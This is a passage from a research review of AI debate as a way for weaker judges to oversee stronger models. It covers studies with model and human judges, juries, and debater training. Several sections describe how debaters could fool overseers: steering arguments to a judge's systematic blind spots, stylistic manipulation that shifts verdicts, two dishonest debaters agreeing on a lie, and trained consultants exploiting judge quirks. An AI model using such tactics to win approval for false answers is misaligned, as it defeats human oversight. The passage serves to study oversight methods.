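Kenton and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the judges' training, since developers tune chatbots to answer questions and rarely to judge arguments. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning over better reasoning in the debate.

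### Two wrong programs

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research reported an experiment in which debaters wrote their own answers. In one format, two copies of a model each solved the same problem and then argued about the solutions. A weaker judge ruled on each solution separately, so it could accept or reject both. In another format, one copy proposed a solution and the other criticised it. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of the larger GPT-5-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

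Debate lost to consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. The worst losses came when both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks, GPT-5-nano ruled correctly on 62% of these cases after hearing two separate consultants, but only 11% after a debate. It approved 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the programs, 39% with consultants and 90% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. This can't be the whole explanation, because debate also lost in several conditions with a single proposer.

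The judge did as well or better in nearly every condition when it saw the solutions without any speeches, which is a more damaging result for debate. On the programming tasks, debates between two GPT-5-mini proposers changed 21% of the verdicts relative to that baseline, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

Debate beat consultancy in only one case, on the grid puzzles with one proposer and a critic, when the researchers kept the best of four candidate speeches. Judge accuracy was then 80.1% with debate and 75.0% with consultancy. Without this selection, accuracy was 72.6% with debate and 78.0% with consultancy.

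### One proposer and one critic

Three months later the same team reported a positive result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used only the format with one proposer. The proposer solves a problem. The critic, who is free to agree, reads the solution, decides whether it is right and explains why. Both can then make two further speeches before the judge rules.

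The team scored judges by macro-F1, which, unlike plain accuracy, does not reward a judge for approving everything. For right solutions,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of right solutions the judge approved, $FP$ the number of wrong ones it approved and $FN$ the number of right ones it rejected. The same calculation for wrong solutions gives a second score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who approves everything is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it scores zero on wrong solutions.

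The table shows macro-F1 scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. It covers the May experiments and the maths problems the team added in June. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. gpt-oss is a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
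|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
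| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate significantly outperformed consultancy (where the judge sees the solution with its author's defence) in five of the eight rows. In the three of these from the May paper, most of the improvement came from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right solutions about as often as under consultancy.

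The column for the solution alone is the fairest comparison with ordinary AI grading, and debate improves on it by more than about one point in only four rows. With gpt-oss on maths, the judge did no better after a debate than with the solution alone, because the author's defence had misled the judge and the critic only reversed that effect.

One critique gave most of the benefit. In the three May pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. Extra text or computing power doesn't seem to explain the gain. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant difference to one judge and made the other worse.

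### What changed between the two designs?

In the February format with two proposers, each proposer earned approval for its own solution, regardless of what happened to the other's. The team later dropped the format because this gave debaters no incentive to engage with each other. A critic that only says whether the solution is right gives the judge an independent assessment.

The team also changed the problems. Of the 1,140 tasks in the original programming benchmark, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. The team had repaired many of these for the February experiment, but GPT-5-mini solved most of the repaired tasks, so a critic had few errors to catch. For the later experiments, they chose harder problems with more reliable labels, used stronger models, and changed the score from accuracy to macro-F1.

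With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the new rules were not enough by themselves, since Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies and debate did not significantly help it in either.

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, questioned the new score when the team presented the results online. Macro-F1 favours a judge who approves and rejects about equally often. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves 50% of them at random scores 0.50, but one who approves 90% at random scores only about 0.40. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making judges less inclined to approve. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose significantly in the same five rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. They calculated that the change in approval rate would account for about one point of the 14-point gain in macro-F1 for the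 larger Qwen pair on programming.

Michael's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a critic who is free to agree has no reason to defend a falsehood. He therefore called the method a "scaffolded grader" and said that oversight research should test the adversarial case. The team accepts that this form of debate is not adversarial. Their results show that an honest second opinion from a strong model helps a weaker one to grade, but not what happens when the strong model is trying to get a wrong answer approved.

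### A critic worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated the May pairings where debate helped from the rest. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when reading only the solution, and the judge has to treat the critic's statement as a claim to check.

Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this alone was not enough to help the judge. On programming, gpt-oss-120B was slightly worse as a critic than gpt-oss-20B was as an unaided judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from it. A review of the transcripts found that judges in the successful pairings worked through the problem themselves in at least 78% of their correct verdicts. With a critic, gpt-oss-20B mostly summarised what it had read and worked through the problem in only 16–31% of its correct verdicts, compared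 with 67–82% without one.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and neither condition held in the two unsuccessful ones, so the experiment can't show whether either condition is sufficient on its own. The June update also weakens the case for the second condition. On programming, Qwen3.5-35B correctly classified about 88% of solutions when the critic was right but only about 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because the critic tends to be wrong on hard problems. Still, the team concluded that much of the benefit probably came from judges "rubber stamping" the better model's opinion, despite instructions to check for themselves.

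Replacing the judge had a similar effect. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the programming debates instead of the smaller Qwen model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score hardly changed, but the larger model scored 0.801 from the solution alone, slightly below the smaller judge with a critic (0.833). Pairing the smaller judge with a critic is therefore useful if the larger model can be trusted as a critic but is too expensive to use as a judge, or if the supervisor wants a weaker, more trusted model to make the final decision. In the second case, though, the smaller model has to notice when the critic is wrong, and it was poor at that.

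The judge's instructions also mattered. The original ones told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. Removing these instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774 and halved debate's lead to 7.3 points. Checking helps only if the judge can do it properly, and in some of the debates where the judge overruled a right solution that both debaters supported, it had invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake.

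The team sensibly recommends testing both conditions before using debate to grade answers. But measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge requires problems with known answers. A supervisor would have to assume that the result also holds for the open-ended research questions where people most want help.

### Letting the debaters agree

If weak judges have trouble choosing between two strong arguments, one option is to spare them the choice. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two expert models discuss a question until they agreed. Each turn has three steps:

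1. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
2. It decides how confident it is in each answer.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.

The discussion stops when the models agree or after five turns, and the judge then answers. In the standard debates used for comparison, each model has to defend its first answer throughout.

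The experiment used 620 multiple-choice questions from three sets of very hard exam problems. On each question, the two experts had given different answers, exactly one of which was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Help for the judge | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

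Debate's 49.2% is about what a judge would score by choosing between the two experts at random. The experts' separate explanations were more useful to the judge than their debate. This agrees with Elasky and Nakasako's February result, although Jiang's team used different models and questions.

A judge who always followed the more accurate expert in each pair would have been right on 64.6% of these questions on average, slightly more than the 62.1% for disagreement resolution. To remove this shortcut, the researchers repeated the test on a balanced sample in which each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set, and its accuracy averaged about 59% across them. The discussion therefore brought the experts slightly closer to the truth.

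The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed almost nothing, because the experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions in every set and it adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of those agreed answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap", and they assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason in good faith. Irving and colleagues rejected cooperative rules in 2018 because two dishonest debaters could agree on a lie. A judge that accepts nearly every consensus would not catch it.

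The advantage also reversed with better judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 experts, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges on each set of questions by their unaided scores. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate. The two stronger groups did better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The stronger judges could apparently benefit from an argument that the weakest could not follow.

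### Claims that people already have opinions about

The experiments on programming, maths and exam questions used models as judges. Two studies with human judges gave more encouraging results, on simpler questions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, then answered again. The models had reference articles that the participants could not see, so their advantage over the participants was partly that they had more information.

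Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. People with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference. Their accuracy rose by about 7 points with debate and fell by about 7 with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both methods, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

Much of debate's advantage came from fewer judges abandoning right answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge switched to the wrong one about half the time. In debates, someone always argued against the wrong answer. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

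Debate also reduced overconfidence, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). Participants scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50%". After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is considerably worse than 0.25.

### 507 people and 100 questions about technology

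*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) is the largest study with human judges. It reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides without any source material. Each person saw only one session, so earlier debates could not affect their judgement.

The questions were grouped by topic, with general and specific questions in each group. One general question was whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. A related specific question was whether the United States restricted an existing supersonic passenger market in the 1970s or only funded unsuccessful research. The debater for the true answer pointed to Concorde and the American ban on supersonic flights over land. The other debater replied that a country can't ban something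 that doesn't exist. About half the participants in each experiment started out believing the false answer to the general question.

Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 right answers) to 57.6% (53 right answers; p = 0.028). Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. This pattern makes it unlikely that people improved just by guessing again, which could have raised accuracy because the group started below 50%.

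Most of the gain came from people who began with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, a large improvement but still below chance. Consultancy did not help. Accuracy in the consultancy group of 80 went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The researchers also tested whether a debate would help people answer a related question, such as one about the supersonic airliner that crashed in 2000. Before the debate, 50.6% of people answered the debated question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the related one correctly. The paper presents this as evidence that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), and the before and after figures come from different questions. The difference between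 the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment leaves open whether the benefit transfers.

Model judges had mixed results on the same debates. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no starting belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
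| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models already knew most of the answers, so these tests are weak evidence about judges who lack the knowledge to answer. To simulate such judges, the researchers instructed models to hold the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%) but not for the other three large models. The accuracy of Sonnet judges with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers also told the models to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of these results may show how a model balances conflicting instructions and not how persuasive the debate was.

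### Juries

The October study also tested whether several judges do better than one. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Both gains were statistically significant.

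Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If each of three judges is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3.$$

For $p=0.576$, the accuracy of single judges in the main experiment, this gives about 61%. When $p$ is below one half, voting lowers accuracy, so a debate that moves people from below 50% to above it looks more effective once their votes are combined. Individuals in these groups improved by 13 points, and the groups improved by 19. The votes reused judgements from the other experiments, so they are not independent confirmation that debate works.

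Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, small groups discussed the question in a chat room after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

Juries of models were less successful. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and requiring a consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Juries of seven were not significantly better than juries of three. Copies of one model also tended to give in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right. In juries of seven copies, 16.5% of judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.6% of those in a mistaken minority.

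This reversed in juries that mixed models from different developers. In mixed juries of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges switched to the majority's answer, compared with 27.8% of mistaken ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, such as age and education, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

### When did debate help?

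Debate helped most when the judge started out unsure and could follow the point in dispute. The people in the October study knew little about the technologies but could understand an argument about whether Concorde had carried passengers. Gemma 7B and Gemma-3-4B often could not use a debate. A judge as capable as the debaters gained little, as in the test with Qwen3.5-122B, or lost accuracy, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in 2024.

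This suggests that debate helps in a middle range, where the debaters know something useful and the judge can recognise it. The October paper offers much the same explanation, but tentatively, because the study did not vary the gap between judge and debaters directly. Its human judges fit this explanation only if "capability" means the ability to follow the argument at hand, since by most measures of technical knowledge they were further from Claude Opus 4.5 than any two models in the study were from each other.

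The studies conflict over whether the judge should think independently. Elasky and colleagues found that the judges who benefited were those who checked the critic's claims. In 2024, however, step-by-step reasoning did not help judges and sometimes hurt them. Newer models reason more reliably, which may explain the difference. But in Jiang's experiment, a judge who never checked anything would have done almost as well as the real judges.

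The studies also differ on how well models stand in for people. GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates correctly 78.5% of the time when told to imitate the human participants, including their beliefs, and 69.8% of the time without those instructions. The participants themselves were right 70.1% of the time. In the October study, models were much less accurate when given a starting belief. That study gave half its judges a false belief about the topic of the debate, which is a stronger handicap than a general attitude to the pandemic. Either way, results from model judges are a poor predictor of how people would do.

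In these studies, people judged short factual claims, while only models judged programs, answers to maths problems and graduate-level science. None of the experiments therefore shows whether debate would help a person find a flaw in a program they could read but not fully understand.

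## Which errors of human judges survive a debate?

An opponent can quote the passage that a dishonest consultant would have left out, but helps much less when the judge already has a false intuition. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the 2023 experiment with hidden stories, the dishonest side played to such an intuition and won in roughly 7 of 154 debates and 6 of 96 consultancies.

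### Errors that voting can't remove

An error is *random* if another judge, or the same judge on another day, would probably get the claim right, as when someone misreads a number or loses concentration. An error is *systematic* if most judges get the same kind of claim wrong for the same reason. You can't distinguish the two from average accuracy alone, because both can produce the same score.

Suppose judges are wrong about 20% of claims. If the errors are random, each judge has an independent 20% chance of getting any given claim wrong. If they are systematic, one claim in five might be of a kind that 90% of judges get wrong, while only 2.5% of judges get each of the other claims wrong. The average is still 20%, since $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.025=0.2$.

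| Share of wrong verdicts | One judge | Majority of nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 2% |
| Systematic errors, ordinary mix of claims | 20% | 20% |
| Systematic errors, debater steers towards claims that fool people | 90% | 99.9% |

Voting removes most random errors, which is the effect behind Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). Voting doesn't help with systematic errors, because when a claim fools most people, the majority is almost certain to be wrong about it.

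The errors in the last row of the table are the dangerous ones in training. If errors are random, a debater gains nothing by choosing one claim over another, because every claim is equally likely to fool the judge. But systematic errors let some arguments win more often than they should, and reinforcement learning makes those arguments more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of the same effect in safety research done by AI agents, whose mistakes would tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

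### Four detective stories

Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested whether a debater's style can shift verdicts in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). Two models debated who was guilty in a short detective story that the judge had not read. One accused the true culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Each side presented some facts, made its argument and gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence.

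The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles, designed to exploit first impressions, a preference for longer answers, deference to technical-sounding language, and a tendency to miss faulty logic. There were 68 debates in total: two versions of each style for each side of four stories, plus one unaltered debate per story. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

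Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the style (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise split evenly, a side would win about 59% of verdicts when it used the style and about 41% when its opponent did. Half of the rewrites favoured the true culprit, so the shift was towards whoever used the style, honest or not. For comparison, debate's lead over consultancy with human judges and hidden stories was about 10 points.

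The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant, and the differences between them were well within what chance could produce. The experiment is therefore evidence that the four styles have an effect taken together, but it can't show which of them work.

The researchers also screened the rewritten debates before showing them to people. They gave each one to six models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. Unscreened rewrites would probably have a smaller effect. But training would select for winning arguments much more heavily than this screening did, so 8.6 points isn't an upper limit.

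A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote speeches but kept the opponent's turns from the original debate, so its rebuttal responded to a speech that the judge never saw. They conclude that presentation can influence judgements even when the other side can respond, but the opponent in their experiment had no chance to respond to the style. They also didn't test debates in which both sides used such a style, which self-play would probably produce.

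Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The paper attributes this difference to speaking order, but that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the two pairs of stories may have differed in difficulty. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found the opposite, an advantage for the debater who speaks second.

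### Sixteen hours of checking

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI system would give by itself. Outside the laboratory, people often see the system's answer first and know that it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects the way people check its answers.

In their main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants:

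1. said how likely they thought each answer was;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate;
3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online;
4. gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 that was meant to help them check its answer.

Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants each spent about sixteen hours on research but on average scored no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answer every time.

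Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

That is partly reasonable. Someone who looks for a flaw and finds none has some reason to trust the answer more. But someone who finds a flaw should lose much more confidence than the others gain. Across all the wrong answers, people who weighed the evidence correctly should have become less confident on average, at least on the log-odds scale the researchers used. The participants became more confident, which points to a bias.

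The research questions that GPT-4 suggested were also not very good. For the twelve questions it got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An earlier experiment, described in the extended version, was closer to debate. In it, 192 people questioned a chatbot about similar problems, and half of them first read an argument for each of the two answers. That half moved less towards the chatbot's answer and were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this last comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the arguments did not significantly increase the improvement from people's first answers, and they made the probabilities people gave less accurate. Showing people the other side seems to make them defer less to a machine, as debate requires,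 but people in this experiment still did not outperform the chatbot.

Recchia's team also re-examined the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an unreliable chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, people gave more right answers after shorter conversations, and did best when they didn't consult the chatbot at all. They may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. This raises the score only while people know things the model doesn't. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions probably lead to longer conversations anyway.

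Neither of the new experiments included a multi-round debate, and the researchers say their results are little evidence about oversight methods in general. But they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that argued for the answer it believed.

### Hiding a lie where the judge will miss it

The 2018 argument for debate is that an honest critic can always lead the judge to a false leaf claim. This doesn't help if the judge then decides that the claim is true. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of leaf claims. The proposer, who chooses how to split the argument, could try to place the falsehood among the remaining 1%. If this worked, the proposer would keep winning with false answers, even though the judge would still score 99% on a random sample of claims. This is a different problem from obfuscated arguments, where the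 critic loses because it can't find the false step.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata set out this problem formally in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that what matters is the judge's worst performance on the claims a debater can reach, rather than average performance. In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, described debaters steering arguments towards a judge's "cognitive blind spots". Kovařík and Carey had already written in 2019 that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or win with promises and threats that it couldn't carry out, as long as the judge believed them.

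Geoffrey Irving, who also works at the institute, had proposed a partial defence a year earlier. The theory of debate starts from an imagined long checking procedure, $M$, in which people, $H$, answer many questions on the way to a verdict. Debate is a shortcut to the procedure's result, so it can be no more reliable than $M(H)$. Asking more people can deal with random errors, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to reach its verdict through other questions.

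Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people's errors are rare but that nobody knows where they are:

$$P_{x\sim\mu}\big[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ describes how often each question $x$ comes up. The critic, Bob, may then choose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions and replace people's answers to them with his own.

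Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, so Bob can replace 20 answers. If Alice's conclusion is false and she would win only because of people's mistakes, she loses, because there are at most 20 mistakes and Bob can correct them all. If her conclusion is true, Bob can replace 20 right answers with wrong ones. She still wins if she needs 51 out of 100 answers in her favour and has 75, because Bob can only reduce them to 55, but she loses if her whole case depends on one answer. Like the newer debate rules, this rule rejects fragile arguments even when their conclusions are true.

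The rule assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and its result depends heavily on $\mu$. Even if people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could steer almost every debate to those questions. Irving notes that researchers can see which questions the debates lead to. But they would still have to assume that people rarely get those questions wrong.

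In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai asked how to choose $\varepsilon$ for questions without known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who have more time. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly, which bases the limit on practicality rather than safety. A further objection was that any single topic is a tiny part of everything people could be asked, so Bob might be able to replace every answer that matters to Alice's case. Nobody seems to have tested the rule in an experiment.

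### Training, juries and warnings

One remedy is to train the judges. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tested this with small neural networks as judges. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. When judges trained on the exchanges they had to judge, the two methods were about equally effective. But this training requires known answers, so people would have to practise on questions they can already settle before judging ones they can't.

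Liu's team suggests checklists, partly because similar aids have made courtroom judges' verdicts more consistent. Consistency is good evidence of fewer random errors, but judges who overlook the same thing can also agree with each other. To correct that shared error, a checklist would have to direct their attention to what they overlook. Physical evidence is one candidate, since participants who focused on it when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The study didn't test whether telling people to look for such evidence would help.

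Another proposal is to use juries. Voudouris expects them to help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but warns that they can make shared biases worse. In the detective stories, for example, if a style raises a side's chance of winning each juror's vote from 50% to 58.6%, its chance of winning a majority of nine similar jurors rises to about 70%.

Jurors therefore need to make different mistakes, but models from different companies often make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models supplied only about as much information as two independent judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, the best of ten three-member juries was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. People's mistakes may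 vary more. Voting after a debate improved people's accuracy in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, but the debaters weren't trying to exploit a bias that the jurors shared.

The original proposal relied on the opponent to expose manipulation, and some indirect evidence suggests this could work. In the detective study, the 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked which side had used a style only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased. Only 30% of those who saw a rewritten debate correctly identified the side that had used a style, so most judges would need someone to tell them.

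Judges may not correct an error even when a debater points it out, at least when the judge is a model. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues reviewed twelve logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. The honest debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge did not use this information. Kenton and colleagues have since found, again with model judges, that adding an opponent during training reduces how much a model exploits the judge's errors. Researchers could test human judges directly by repeating the detective debates with new rebuttals that respond to the rewritten speeches and, in some cases, name the tactic.

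## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

The debaters in most of these experiments were not trained to debate. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training could make the results better or worse. Debaters might get better at finding real flaws, or they might learn which false objections a judge believes. Only a few teams have trained models to debate, most of them in 2026.

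### An early gain on hidden stories

An attempt at Anthropic in 2023 to train models to win debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. The first positive result came a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Samuel Arnesen and two colleagues at New York University trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read.

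At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played the debate out from both, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in that debater's answer. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on verdicts from human judges because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

Training raised the model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the trained model debated each other than when two copies of the untrained model did. The gain was small but, over 433 questions, very unlikely to be due to chance. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge was no more accurate with them.

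The table shows the judge's average accuracy over the course of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between one consultant and a debate closes when the judge hears both sides, even if neither answers the other. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. The debaters had therefore probably not learned to refute each other, but they had learned to show the judge more of the story, quoting 96% more words from it than untrained debaters did. Consultants came to repeat themselves, and by the end of training 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

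The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. Their win rates with GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that some of what the consultants learned exploited quirks of the original judge.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, so their experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose correct answers. The judge also couldn't see the story, so it may have benefited only from the extra quotations.

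### Training a proposer against a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed both limits by letting the proposer choose its own answer and letting the judge see the whole problem.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. As proposer, it wrote a solution to a maths problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. As critic, it read the solution and wrote an objection. It could reason privately before writing in either role. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times and split the reward in proportion, so if six verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

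The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer with no critic, and another whose reward came from the known answers instead of the judge.

At its best, the proposer solved 74.7% of new problems after training with a critic, 72.6% after training without one, and 77.3% after training on the known answers. The critic therefore closed this much of the gap:

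$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%.$$

Out of 1,000 problems, the critic was worth about 21 more right answers, and knowing the answers was worth about 47.

The 45% figure is rough because it rests on only four runs with a critic, three without and one with known answers. With so few runs, luck could account for part of a two-point difference. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

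The results after the proposer's accuracy peaked are more convincing. Without a critic, its accuracy then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the proposer stayed near its best and the judge's performance held up for much longer. This makes debate safer for tasks without known answers, where nobody can tell when to stop training.

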